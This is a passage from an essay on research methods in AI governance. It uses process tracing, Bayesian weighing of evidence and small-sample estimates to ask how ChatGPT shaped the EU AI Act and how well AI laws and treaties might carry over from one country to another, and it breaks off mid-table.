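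Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, with a separate regime for "foundation models", which people can adapt to many uses. The Council wanted to regulate general-purpose *systems* that might end up in high-risk uses and leave the details for later, while Parliament wanted to write requirements for the underlying *models* into the law, according to a note from the Council's presidency (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023). The deal of December 2023 included duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for those that pose a systemic risk. Fortune (2023) listed adversarial testing and incident reporting among the stricter duties.

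### Three explanations and what each predicts

The claim that ChatGPT caused the rules could mean several things, which are easiest to tell apart by asking what the Act would have contained without ChatGPT.

| Explanation | The Act without ChatGPT | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | No rules on general-purpose AI | No such rules in drafts before December 2022 |
| Strengthening | Duties on general-purpose systems, but no separate regime for models | Some duties in early drafts, and a regime for models only after ChatGPT |
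| Same path | Much the same rules as now | Drafts already moving towards a regime for models before ChatGPT |

The same-path explanation covers several possible causes, including campaigning by the Future of Life Institute, general progress in AI and the example of other governments.

The trigger explanation fails a hoop test, because the Council had agreed to regulate general-purpose systems before ChatGPT was released. This doesn't quite rule the explanation out, since the Council might have dropped the duties later. The Council had already gone from exempting these systems to regulating them within six months, and Fortune reported that France joined Germany in 2023 in warning against too much regulation of general-purpose models. But it seems unlikely that a title with unanimous support would have disappeared completely.

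The November 2022 text can't separate the other two explanations so easily, because both predict some early duties. Parliament's timing doesn't help either. Its regime for models came after ChatGPT, but according to the Council's November text, Parliament's committees planned to vote in the first quarter of 2023, so its position would have come after ChatGPT whatever had prompted it. The Council, though, had worked on the Act for 19 months by November 2022 and still had no separate duties for models, which somewhat favours the strengthening explanation.

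Participants' accounts also support it. Dragoș Tudorache, who co-led Parliament's work on the Act, told Table.Media in May 2023 that "the reality has changed since the fall" (*AI rapporteur*, 2023). That October he told Fleming-Jones that ChatGPT "had not really surfaced" when the Council adopted its position (*EU AI Act nearing agreement despite three key roadblocks*, 2023). But Tudorache was trying to persuade governments to accept Parliament's regime, and pointing to changed circumstances is a polite way to ask for a concession. He might have made this argument even if Parliament had planned the regime all along.

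Uuk's account is more informative because part of it goes against his interests. His organisation had warned about the gap in 2021, so he has a reason to emphasise early warnings over ChatGPT. He does, but he also writes that ChatGPT made the problem "politically impossible to ignore". Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* reports that Gabriele Mazzini, the main drafter of the Commission's proposal, partly blames ChatGPT's timing for the Act's problems. Mazzini has an obvious reason to prefer an explanation that doesn't involve his own draft.

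The presidency's draft of 28 November 2023 set the threshold for the most powerful models at 10²⁶ computing operations, whereas the final Act set it at 10²⁵. The drafters probably took the higher figure from President Biden's executive order of four weeks earlier, which is some evidence of American influence. But this doesn't help much in choosing between the explanations, because the order may itself have been a response to ChatGPT.

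Here is one way to combine the main evidence. Each probability is a rough judgement of the chance of finding that row's evidence if the explanation is true, given the evidence in the rows above.

| | Trigger | Strengthening | Same path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Council agrees on duties before ChatGPT | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Those duties cover systems and leave details for later | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
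| Participants with different interests credit ChatGPT with changing the politics | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| **Final probability** | **4%** | **77%** | **19%** |

For the strengthening explanation, multiplying down the column gives 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.576. The other two columns give 0.032 and 0.144, and 0.576 is 77% of the total.

The case against the trigger explanation is fairly robust. A reader would have to start out thinking the trigger explanation was 18 times as likely as the strengthening explanation to end up undecided between them. The choice between the strengthening and same-path explanations is much less certain. A sceptic might say that the Council would have left models alone in 2022 under either explanation, and that participants like to credit famous events. Changing the same-path column to 0.80 and 0.60 in those two rows lowers the strengthening explanation to 55% and raises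 the same-path explanation to 42%.

So ChatGPT almost certainly didn't start the EU's work on general-purpose AI, but it probably made the rules stronger and shifted them towards models. Parliament's working drafts from autumn 2022 are the best place to look for further evidence. If they already included separate duties for models, the same-path explanation would become the most likely.

### What a count of regulatory events adds

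One analysis studied ChatGPT's influence quantitatively, combining more than a decade of news coverage with Google search data and a hand-coded list of regulatory events from 2015 to 2025. AI regulatory events averaged 0.15 per month before ChatGPT's release and 1.00 per month afterwards. The volume of news coverage didn't improve predictions of regulation that already accounted for search interest. But the statistical tests couldn't show whether public attention leads to regulation, or whether laws, news coverage and AI capabilities were simply all rising together.

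Steady growth could produce the same figures even if ChatGPT had no effect. If the data cover every month from January 2015 to December 2025, and regulatory events doubled about every 20 months throughout, the monthly average after November 2022 would still be nearly seven times the average before it. Researchers can't distinguish a sudden jump from steady growth by comparing two averages. They would need to check whether the monthly rate rose suddenly after ChatGPT's release, which is hard because there was only about one event every seven months before it.

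A count covers many governments, so it can show whether regulation increased generally after ChatGPT, which the drafts from Brussels can't, however detailed they are. However, it records the AI Act's adoption as one event whether or not the Act covers general-purpose models, so it would miss the change that ChatGPT most likely caused. It also can't distinguish a law that was years in the making from Italy's ChatGPT ban, which couldn't have happened without ChatGPT.

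The drafts also reveal an omission in the analysis. The analysis treats the AI Act as probably the clearest example of a new product forcing legislators to revise a law, because the original proposal had no provisions for general-purpose models, but it leaves out the Council's work in 2022.

A researcher could combine the two approaches by tracing a random sample of the events after November 2022. If half of the measures in the sample were in draft before ChatGPT's release, ChatGPT can't have prompted that half, though it may have sped those measures up or changed them. Tracing would also reveal which governments were following one another, which the monthly totals don't show.

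### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that the probabilities are made up. Nobody can look up the chance that the Council would have agreed on those duties in a world where Parliament later dropped them. Fairfield and Charman largely accept this. They write that numbers may simply disguise the ambiguity of words "with false precision", and that giving a range instead of a single figure only moves the arbitrariness elsewhere. They recommend trying several starting probabilities, or publishing only the likelihood ratios so that readers can use their own.

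Humphreys and Jacobs allow for uncertainty about how informative a piece of evidence is. Suppose a researcher is sure that a clue has a 10% chance of appearing if an explanation is false, but treats every chance from 0 to 100% as equally plausible if the explanation is true. The average of those values is 50%, so finding the clue raises the explanation's probability from 50% to 0.50/(0.50 + 0.10), or 83%. Fairfield and Charman correctly reply that within a single case only this average matters, so the researcher could have assumed 50% from the start. With several cases, the uncertainty does matter, because the researcher can learn from each one how often the clue appears.

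The best defence of using numbers is that researchers make these judgements anyway. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, credits Humphreys with the point that Bayesian analysis makes them transparent. In the EU example, the two sets of numbers show that a sceptic and a believer agree about the trigger explanation but disagree about how much weight to give the Council's silence on models and the participants' accounts. Fairfield and Charman think the method is most useful for locating such disagreements. They expect it to add little when the evidence is overwhelming, and warn that when the evidence is mixed, small changes in the numbers can change the conclusion.

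Several pieces of evidence may also share one source, in which case they count as only one. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) describes ChatGPT as spurring discussion of foundation models during the final negotiations. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, write that ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators. If five accounts like these were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 2, their combined ratio would be 32, enough to raise a 50% probability to 97%. If all five repeated a story from the same few insiders, the combined ratio would still be 2 and the probability would rise only to 67%.

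Fairfield and Charman deal with this by asking how surprising each new piece of evidence is, given the evidence already counted. They therefore treated interviews with Chile's former president and a finance ministry official as one piece of evidence, since the two had probably discussed the reform and shared an account of it. The EU calculation has a single row for all the participants for the same reason. Fairfield and Charman admit that these connections can be extremely difficult to work out, because two pieces of evidence may be related under one explanation and unrelated under another.

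Official records often omit motives. In its note of November 2023, the presidency gives both institutions' aim as sharing responsibilities "more fairly" between the companies that build and use AI, and doesn't mention ChatGPT when explaining the compromise. But officials would probably have written the same thing even if they had discussed nothing but ChatGPT. Fairfield and Charman recommend treating the evidence as "source S stated X" rather than as X itself. In one of their examples, a president's adviser tells a researcher that Congress passed a pension reform because of the president's public appeals. The adviser would have every incentive to say this even if the real reason was bribery, so the interview does little to rule out bribery unless the researcher has good reason to trust the adviser. The omission of ChatGPT from the note is likewise barely evidence against ChatGPT's influence.

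The hardest objection to answer is that researchers can invent an explanation after seeing the evidence. The strengthening explanation fits the EU's drafts well, partly because anyone who has read them would know to define it that way. Fairfield and Charman require a researcher who thinks of a new explanation to redo the analysis with new starting probabilities. Their method also penalises explanations that would fit almost anything. In the Chilean case, the claim that the right's supporters had less to lose fits a reform in 2005 but also one several years earlier or later. The actual date was therefore less probable under that claim than under Fairfield's explanation, and the 3 decibels reflect this difference.

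These safeguards help, but a researcher who already knows the evidence can still choose probabilities that favour a preferred explanation. Writing down what each explanation predicts before reading the archives would make this harder. This isn't always possible with a law as well known as the AI Act, but it would be easy with a law the researcher hasn't studied yet.

The full method is also slow. Fairfield and Charman's appendix on the Chilean reform is longer than the original article, which covered three other cases too. They found that a day or two of intensive workshops wasn't enough to teach people to use the method properly, and that learners' reasoning may get worse before it gets better. They therefore don't want every study to include the calculations. They suggest that researchers work through one case in full to show how they weigh evidence, and present the rest as ordinary narrative.

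## From a mechanism in one place to outcomes elsewhere

Even if process tracing establishes that an AI rule worked in one country and how it worked, another government that copies the rule can get a different result. The second country may lack something the rule depends on, another mechanism may counteract the rule, or the rule may work in the same way but with a much smaller effect.

Under mandatory incident reporting, for example, AI companies must tell a regulator about serious failures, the regulator works out the cause, and companies fix the fault before it does more harm. The figures below are for two invented countries, K and L, with identical rules. K has a large, skilled regulator, while L has four officials who also handle telecoms complaints.

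| Step | Country K | Country L |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents in a year | 100 | 100 |
| Companies report the incident | 80 | 40 |
| The regulator investigates | 60 | 4 |
| The regulator finds a cause that companies can fix | 30 | 2 |
| Companies fix it and prevent a repeat | 24 | 1 |

Tracing the one repeat incident prevented in L would reveal the same mechanism as in K. But companies in K are twice as likely to report an incident, the regulator is 7.5 times as likely to investigate a report, and companies are 1.6 times as likely to fix the cause. Multiplied together, these differences make the effect 24 times as large in K.

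Now suppose engineers at rival companies used to warn one another informally, which prevented six repeats a year in each country. Once reports can lead to fines, company lawyers stop the warnings. On balance, the rule then prevents 18 repeats in K and causes five extra ones in L.

L's government might not notice, because 40 reports a year could look like a good safety record. *Drawing Contingent Generalizations from Case Studies* (Bennett, 2022) describes a similar mistake by health experts during the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa. Reported cases fell because frightened communities had chased away health workers and sick people were avoiding clinics, but the experts thought the outbreak was under control.

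### Cartwright on supporting factors

Cartwright (2012), in *Will This Policy Work for You?*, separates the claim that a policy works somewhere from the claim that "it will work for us". A good experiment can establish the first claim, but the second takes a lot of further evidence.

Her main example is a programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that taught mothers about nutrition and gave their children extra food. Malnutrition fell, and World Bank evaluators credited this and other nutrition programmes with half to three-quarters of the fall. Bangladesh then copied the programme. After six years, Save the Children UK found malnutrition equally common in areas with and without it, although caregivers in the programme areas knew more about looking after children.

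One reason was that families often gave a child the project's food instead of the usual meal, which went to someone else. Another was that mothers often didn't decide what their children ate. In rural Bangladesh men did the shopping, and in households with a mother-in-law, she was in charge of the women's work.

Cartwright thinks the two places probably did share a causal principle, but a more abstract one than "teach mothers and supply food". Children eat better when the people who control their food know about nutrition, put the child first and have more food to give. Mothers in Tamil Nadu fitted that description, but many in Bangladesh didn't. Incident reporting may rest on a similar principle, that failures become rarer when someone who can get a fault fixed hears about it. K's regulator is much better able to get faults fixed than L's four officials are.

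She also puts the point in an equation:

outcome = a + b × policy + other causes

An experiment measures the average of b, the effect of the policy. But b isn't a fixed number, because it depends on the supporting factors around each person or company. In a simpler version of the reporting example, the rule prevents 10 incidents a year at a company where engineers can file reports themselves. At a company where lawyers must approve every report, it causes 5 more, because staff stop writing problems down. If engineers can file reports at 80% of companies in K and 20% of those in L, the average number of incidents prevented per company is

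K: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7

L: 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −2

A perfect experiment in K would measure the effect there correctly, but the effect in L would have the opposite sign. Cartwright advises looking for a good mix of supporting factors rather than the same mix as in the experiment. L could, for example, give engineers a legal right to file reports.

### Steel on where to compare

The calculation for L adjusted K's result for how common the supporting factor was in L. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, explains that this may not be enough, because two places can also differ in how strongly a factor acts and in whether the causal path exists at all. In his example, extra teaching helps pupils in one place review their lessons, but elsewhere other pupils look down on those who need it, and the results of those pupils suffer. The figure of −2 for L depends on the rule having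 the same effects there as in K, where it prevented 10 incidents at one type of company and caused 5 at the other.

Checking this could take so much research in L that the study of K becomes unnecessary. Philosophers call this problem the extrapolator's circle. *Models and mechanisms* therefore sets two tests for any method of applying a finding from one population to another. The method must work despite relevant differences between the populations, and it must work with limited information about the second.

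The philosopher Daniel Steel proposes *comparative process tracing*. The researcher traces the mechanism where it is well understood, then compares that place with the new one only at the stages where they are most likely to differ. Comparing late stages that every effect must pass through is especially useful, because earlier differences matter only if they change what happens there. Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a mould poison that causes cancer in several animal species. People exposed to it also had more liver cancer, but many of them had hepatitis B, which causes the same disease. Comparing how rats and humans process the poison gave researchers another way to judge whether it causes liver cancer in humans.

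For incident reporting, the late stage is when a company changes its product after a warning. If companies in L ignore warnings, the rule can't prevent repeat incidents there, however many reports the regulator receives.

Even a successful comparison supports only a modest conclusion. Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, sets out Steel's argument that a cause with a positive effect in one population also has a positive effect in a second if the mechanism is intact in at least some members of the second and no other mechanism pushes the opposite way. L's one prevented repeat would be enough to show that the mechanism is intact, so the argument can't distinguish an effect of 1 from an effect of 24. If lawyers stop the informal warnings, the argument doesn't apply.

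Khosrowi's main objection is that researchers can't examine the late stages of a mechanism before they have happened. People had already eaten aflatoxin when researchers asked whether it caused their cancer, but when a government is deciding whether to adopt a reporting rule, none of its companies has yet received a warning under it. Khosrowi argues that statistics about the new place can't make up for this missing evidence and suggests using qualitative evidence. In L, a researcher could look at what the aviation or medicines regulator does with the reports it already gets. That is probably the best evidence available before the rule exists, though AI companies may not respond as airlines do.

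### Bennett on contingent generalisation

Bennett recommends *contingent generalisations*, which apply only to cases that share a stated combination of features. These features are called scope conditions because they limit where a causal claim is meant to hold. One such claim might be that the incident-reporting rule reduces repeat incidents where the regulator can investigate at least half of the reports and engineers can file them without approval.

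How widely a finding applies depends on the mechanism behind it and on how common that mechanism's conditions are. Bennett imagines a voter who backs an unexpected candidate and explains that the candidate is her sister-in-law. The explanation is convincing, but it applies to hardly anyone else. Darwin's theory of natural selection came from observing a few species, yet its mechanism should operate in all living things.

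A scope condition is useful for prediction only if someone can check it beforehand. "Reporting works where regulators are effective" fails this test if the only evidence that a regulator is effective is that reporting worked. Each extra condition also means the claim covers fewer places. If 40 governments are considering a reporting rule and each of three unrelated conditions holds for half of them, about five will meet all three.

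Researchers can adjust a theory's scope by studying cases where it should do especially well or badly. Vietnam contained SARS fairly successfully in 2003 despite limited health resources, which is a reason to widen a theory about how countries contain epidemics. If incident reporting failed in K, which has a large and skilled regulator, that would be a strong reason to narrow the claim. Success in K would change little, because researchers would already expect it.

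Cases that meet the same conditions can still turn out differently. In Bennett's preliminary table of epidemic responses, Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone have the same values on all three conditions, but only Liberia attempted a quarantine. He treats this as a reason to trace what happened in each country.

### Goertz and Haggard on tracing every case

The political scientists Gary Goertz and Stephan Haggard want researchers to trace every case that meets the stated scope conditions, or as many as possible. Their programme, large-N qualitative analysis, suits causes or outcomes that are rare enough to study every instance. The researcher counts how often the outcome follows the cause, then examines each case to see whether the cause produced the outcome.

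In *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied 19 cases in which a state tried to use its nuclear weapons to make another state give way. Ten looked like successes, but after examining those ten closely, they concluded that none clearly showed nuclear blackmail working. Other scholars dispute how they coded the cases. If Sechser and Fuhrmann are right, a researcher who had picked one of the ten and accepted the standard account could have explained in detail how nuclear threats succeed, without clear evidence that the threat had worked.

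Suppose 12 governments adopt mandatory AI incident reporting and repeat incidents fall in nine of them. Tracing all 12 cases might show that reports led to the fixes in only six of those nine, and that companies in the other three had already replaced the faulty models. Repeat incidents would then have fallen in 75% of the countries, but because of the rule in only 50%. If we picked one of the nine apparent successes at random, there would be a one-in-three chance that the rule had not caused the fall there.

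Researchers who trace every existing case don't have to choose among them, but their findings may not hold for the next government to adopt the rule, which may have different reasons for adopting it or a weaker regulator. Researchers can also redefine the scope of their claim to exclude the failures, so they should write down the scope conditions before they look at the outcomes.

### The objection from causal heterogeneity

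Tracing a mechanism in every case takes a lot of work, so many researchers trace it in one case that looks typical and assume it works similarly elsewhere. Hertog (2021), in *Taking Causal Heterogeneity Seriously*, objects that the same cause can have different effects in different cases (causal heterogeneity), so a case with a typical outcome may not have a typical effect. A country might look typical because incidents fell by the expected amount, even though reporting had no effect there and incidents fell only because companies happened to switch to a safer model.

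Hertog simulated 10,000 cases to see how often this happens. The cause had a real effect on average, but its strength varied from case to case, and unrelated events also affected the outcome. He counted a case as typical if its outcome was close to the statistical prediction. Among typical cases slightly below the prediction, about 13% had lost nearly half or more of the expected effect, even where the cause was at its strongest. The model in that simulation explained 48% of the variation in outcomes. With a weaker cause and a model that explained 14%, a loss of the same size would remove the effect entirely.

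To test a mechanism that has already been proposed, Hertog would choose a case whose outcome was somewhat *stronger* than predicted. Only 1.6% of those cases had lost as much of the effect, so failing to find the mechanism there is stronger evidence against it. But unusual local circumstances are more likely to have contributed to the outcome in such a case, and a researcher who starts without a hypothesis may mistake them for part of the general mechanism.

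The exact percentages assume that differences in the effect are as large as all the unrelated influences on the outcome, an assumption Hertog admits is arbitrary. Nobody has measured how much the effects of AI rules vary. His objection also doesn't apply to some claims. For example, one well-traced case in which a report led to a fix proves that reporting can work, however much its effect varies elsewhere.

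### Aviation and climate as models for AI

Historical analogies are a hard test for these methods because they apply a finding to a different technology as well as a different place. *Future Trends in Global AI Governance* (Schiff, 2026) considers aviation, climate change, organic food and open-source software as possible models for AI.

Aviation is the obvious model for AI incident reporting. More than 190 states coordinate through a United Nations agency, which adopts standards on safety testing and accident investigation and audits how well states follow them. Even so, the quality of enforcement varies by country, and poorer countries have fewer resources for it. Since this happens in one of the world's most closely monitored industries, an AI treaty would probably also work much better in some countries than in others, even if they all signed the same text.

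Schiff thinks international AI governance currently looks most like the climate regime, which combines shared goals with a lot of national freedom and little enforcement. He notes that most countries have missed their climate targets. That doesn't show they would miss AI targets, because the incentives may differ even where the design is similar. Each country is tempted to leave emissions cuts to others, since everyone shares the benefit, but a country that prevents AI incidents at home keeps much of the benefit. The climate analogy seems better for an agreement to hold back the most powerful models, where one country would bear the burden of restraint and others would share the gain.

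### Testing the nuclear analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as the "strongest precedents" for AI rules with binding commitments and inspections.

Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The mechanism is roughly that a state has less reason to cheat if it expects the inspectors to catch it and other states to respond.

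Inspectors may also need other governments' intelligence to know where to look. Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson (2019) traced every case in their scope and found that the United States shared intelligence with the IAEA when the agency could protect the sources and the suspected country wasn't an American ally. Some cases fitted this pattern only moderately well, but none contradicted it.

| Supporting condition | Nuclear weapons | Does AI meet it? |
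|---|---|---|
| Inspectors can track a scarce ingredient | Yes, enriched uranium and plutonium | Partly. Advanced chips are scarce, but people can copy a trained model |
| Inspectors can tell peaceful from dangerous uses | Often, if they have access | Mostly not. The same model can serve both |
| Governments control the work | Mostly | Partly. Private companies lead, but governments can regulate them |
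| States share intelligence with inspectors | Sometimes | Unknown. No international AI inspectorate exists |
| Rival powers both expect to gain from restraint | Yes, by 1968 | Doubtful. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz reviews, thought not in 2025 |

AI doesn't clearly meet any of the five conditions in full, which is a good reason to doubt that an AI treaty would work the same way as the nuclear one. But this doesn't prove that a treaty would fail, because the conditions come mainly from one regime and nobody knows which of them were necessary. For example, the chemical weapons treaty covers many substances with ordinary industrial uses, so inspections can be useful even when a material has both peaceful and dangerous uses.

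An earlier failure suggests that the scarcity of the ingredient wasn't sufficient for an agreement. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled nuclear raw materials and all dangerous nuclear activities. The ingredient was just as scarce as it was in 1968, but the Soviet Union refused. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They think the 1968 treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop the weapons spreading. This is plausible, but comparing the plan with the treaty can't establish it, because the plan also required much more of the superpowers.

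Hatz defends nuclear analogies by arguing that many of their uses don't require close similarity. People can use them to introduce concepts, warn against approaches that failed and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Close similarity does seem unnecessary for introducing concepts and widening the range of options, but a warning is also a causal prediction. Someone who says that rivals will reject any AI plan that locks in one country's lead, because the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, has to check the conditions that prediction depends on as carefully as someone who expects an AI treaty to succeed.

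### Famous successes and forgotten restraint

Analogies are also prone to selection bias, because people remember the regimes that worked. Bennett warns against inferring the causes of success from "best practice" cases, citing *In Search of Excellence* (1982), a bestselling book about what high-performing companies had in common. Within a few years, most of those companies had average or poor returns. Arms control failures include the Baruch Plan and the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectorate and which the Soviet Union secretly violated on a large scale.

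The bias can also make restraint look rarer than it is, because technologies that nobody built are easy to overlook. People who think nobody can slow AI often point to technologies that spread despite attempts to stop them. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, argues that governments and scientists have held back promising technologies more often than these examples suggest. Suppose governments considered 40 dangerous technologies, built 20 and held back 20. If history books cover 18 of those they built but only four of those they held back, a reader would put the rate of restraint at 4 in 22, or 18%, when it was 50%.

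Maas's argument is a good answer to the claim that restraint never happens, since a single real case refutes that claim. It is weaker evidence that restraint would work for AI. Some technologies were probably abandoned because they were too expensive or not very useful, and governments are unlikely to drop AI for either reason.

### What each kind of claim requires

The evidence that a case must supply depends on how much someone wants to claim from it.

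| Claim | Example | Case evidence it requires |
|---|---|---|
| This can happen | Incident reporting can prevent repeat failures | One well-traced case in which it did |
| This is not necessary | A country can reduce repeat failures without a reporting law | One accurately recorded case with the outcome and without the condition |
| This is how it happened here | Failures fell in K because the regulator warned other companies | Evidence from inside K that fits this explanation better than specific rivals |
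| This usually happens | Most countries that require reporting have fewer repeat failures as a result | Tracing in all cases, or a random sample, within scope conditions set beforehand, including the failures |
| This raises the probability by a given amount | A reporting law raises the chance of a fall in failures by 20 percentage points | Rates with and without the law in many comparable cases, allowance for copying between them, and, for a new country, evidence that it has the supporting conditions |

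## Estimating a probability from a few cases

To estimate how likely an AI bill is to become law, a researcher needs a list of past attempts that includes the failures. No public source seems to provide one. The *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker* (Jones, 2023), last updated in October 2026, covers only a "subset of jurisdictions". The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses 24 countries and warns against drawing conclusions about those it left out.

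The list below consists of proposals that were introduced in a national parliament or put forward by the European Commission after January 2021, and that would give companies binding duties for AI across sectors. If the sponsors filed much the same bill again, both versions share a row.

| Proposal | Introduced | Latest known fate, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU, AI Act | April 2021 | **Enacted** 2024, most high-risk duties postponed |
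| Canada, AI and Data Act | June 2022 | **Lapsed** January 2025 |
| Brazil, Bill 2338 | May 2023 | **Pending** in the lower house |
| Argentina, Romero's bill | 2023 | **Pending**, filed again March 2025 |
| UK, Lord Holmes's bill | November 2023 | **Lapsed** 2024, filed again March 2025 without progress |
| Chile, AI bill | May 2024 | **Pending** in the Senate |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 2024 | **Enacted** December 2024, in force January 2026, most fines deferred |
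| Colombia, AI bill | 2025 | **Pending** in December 2025, later fate unclear |
| Kazakhstan, AI law | By October 2025 | **Enacted** November 2025, in force January 2026 |
| Nigeria, digital economy bill | November 2025 | **Pending** in committee |
| Vietnam, AI law | November 2025 | **Enacted** December 2025, in force March 2026, grace periods into 2027 |
| Kenya, AI bill | February 2026 | **Pending** in committee |

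Four of the twelve proposals became law, two lapsed and six are pending.

At least three of the four laws began with some duties or penalties on hold. South Korea's took effect on 22 January 2026 (Stimson Center, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*), but the International Trade Administration reports that the ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year. Vietnam gave most providers and deployers of existing systems until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 in health, education and finance (Baker McKenzie, *Vietnam Artificial Intelligence Law foundation and outlook*, 2026). Kazakhstan's law took effect two months after the president signed it (Khamidullina and Greshnikov, *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan*, 2026).

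Neither of the lapsed bills lost a vote. Canada's was one of three parts of Bill C-27, which would also have reformed privacy law. A committee was reviewing C-27 clause by clause when prorogation ended all pending bills on 6 January 2025 (Gowling WLG's *Federal privacy reform*). The British bill reached its third reading in the House of Lords on 10 May 2024 (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*), weeks before a general election ended the session. UK Parliament's page on the second version (2025) lists nothing after its first reading.

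Brazil's bill was still pending in the lower house in November 2026, almost two years after the Senate passed it unanimously in December 2024 (Caldero, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*, 2026). Leaders of the lower house had planned a vote for 27 May 2026 but missed the date because of political deadlock and the election calendar (TozziniFreire, *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation*, 2026). Chile's bill passed its lower house in October 2025, and its Senate was still considering it in September 2026 (Lawwwing, *Towards AI Regulation in Chile*, 2026). The bills in Kenya and Nigeria were in committee when Schwab and colleagues finished their search on 30 July 2026.

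### What the rule leaves out

Japan and Taiwan have AI statutes but aren't on the list. Japan's only requires businesses to co-operate with government policy, and there is no penalty for refusing (Taylor Wessing, 2025). Taiwan's puts no obligations on the private sector, according to JD Supra's *AI Watch*. A researcher could reasonably count Japan, since its law does impose a duty. Including both raises the number of enacted laws from 4 of 12 to 6 of 14. Peru is also hard to classify, because its 2023 statute mainly promotes AI and most of the duties came in a 2025 decree.

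Failed bills are much harder to find than laws. In March 2025 the Argentine senator Juan Carlos Romero asked the Senate to take up a bill he had first filed in 2023 (*Proyecto de Ley IA*, Romero, 2025). A list of current bills would not show that the first version had stalled. Colombia's bill was number 442 in one 2025 report (*Informe de ponencia para primer debate al Proyecto de Ley número 442*, Gaceta del Congreso, 2025). By December it was number 43, with an almost identical title, and was again waiting for its first debate (*Informe de ponencia positiva para primer debate al Proyecto de Ley*, Gaceta del Congreso, 2025). AI bills also lapsed in South Korea when the previous National Assembly's term ended in May 2024.

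Four of the six proposals that have finished became law. Counting each filing as a separate case would lower this to four of nine, because the earlier versions in Argentina and Colombia would count as lapsed and the British bill would count as two failures.

Some failures never become bills. Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, but IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* found no AI bill in the government's latest legislative programme. Elsewhere, there are too many bills to check. *Marcos regulatorios de la IA* (Guilera, Pomares and colleagues, 2025) analysed 43 AI bills before Argentina's Congress, and *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) cites Stanford's AI Index as counting 181 AI-related bills proposed in the US Congress in 2023. Most of these probably cover one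 sector or one harm, but some may meet the rule. The list is therefore likely to miss more failures than successes, which makes the success rate look too high.

### What five out of five can show

Suppose a researcher studies five AI laws and finds that all five governments delayed some of the duties. The observed rate is 100%, but the true share among all AI laws could be much lower. If the true share is p, the chance that five randomly chosen laws all have a delay is p⁵. Setting this equal to 5% gives

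p = 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.55

If the true share were 55%, a researcher would find delays in all five cases only one time in twenty, and a lower share would make that result even less likely. Statisticians call 55% the one-sided 95% lower bound, the lowest share that the data don't rule out at this standard. The researcher can therefore conclude little more than that delays happen in most cases.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's *rule of succession* answers a different question, which is how likely the next case is to have the outcome. If s of n cases had it, the rule gives

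(s + 1) / (n + 2)

For five out of five, this is 6/7, or 86%. The chance that the next five laws *all* have a delay is lower, because each one could be the exception:

6/7 × 7/8 × 8/9 × 9/10 × 10/11 = 6/11 ≈ 55%

| Cases studied, all with the outcome | Lower bound on the true share | Chance for the next case | Chance for all of the next five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 80% | 44% |
| 5 | 55% | 86% | 55% |
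| 10 | 74% | 92% | 69% |
| 20 | 86% | 95% | 81% |

(The two figures of 55% in the row for five cases are a coincidence.)

Both calculations assume that the cases are independent and are drawn at random from the population the claim covers. AI laws meet neither condition. If the correlation between any two laws is 0.3, five laws provide about as much information as 2.3 independent ones, and the lower bound falls to roughly 27%. If the researcher chose the five laws because they had delays, neither calculation is valid.

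Laplace's rule also assumes that, before seeing any cases, every true share from 0 to 100% was equally plausible, which is a strong assumption for most political events. With no cases, the rule would give a 50% chance that a country passes an AI law next year, and the same chance that it bans computers. The lower bound doesn't need this assumption. Its 95% is how often the method, used repeatedly, gives a bound at or below the true share, not the probability that the true share is above any particular bound.

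On the real list, at least three of the four enacted laws had a delay. If the count is three, the lower bound is only 25%, while Laplace's rule gives 4/6, or 67%, for the next law. These figures are compatible, but each would give a very different impression if reported alone.

The same arithmetic applies to events that haven't happened. No legislature has repealed any of the four laws, but zero repeals out of four is consistent with a true repeal rate of up to 53%. Even that limit assumes that none of the four will be repealed later, and it's too early to know that because three of them took effect in 2026.

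### Why pending bills aren't failures

Dividing the four laws by all twelve proposals gives a success rate of 4/12, or 33%, but this counts the six pending bills as failures. If all six passed, the rate would be 10/12, or 83%. From the list alone, a researcher can conclude only that the eventual rate will be between 33% and 83%.

Leaving out the pending bills gives 4/6, or 67%, which has a different bias. A bill can pass very quickly. Vietnam's took 13 days from introduction in the National Assembly to adoption, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Artificial Intelligence including authorisation of high-risk AI systems*. Failure usually takes longer, because a bill that nobody wants to vote on can sit in committee until the session ends. So most of the recent bills that have already finished are ones that passed.

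A better question is how many bills pass within a stated time. To answer it, the researcher must count only the bills introduced at least that long ago.

| Time allowed | Proposals introduced at least that long ago | Enacted within that time |
|---|---|---|
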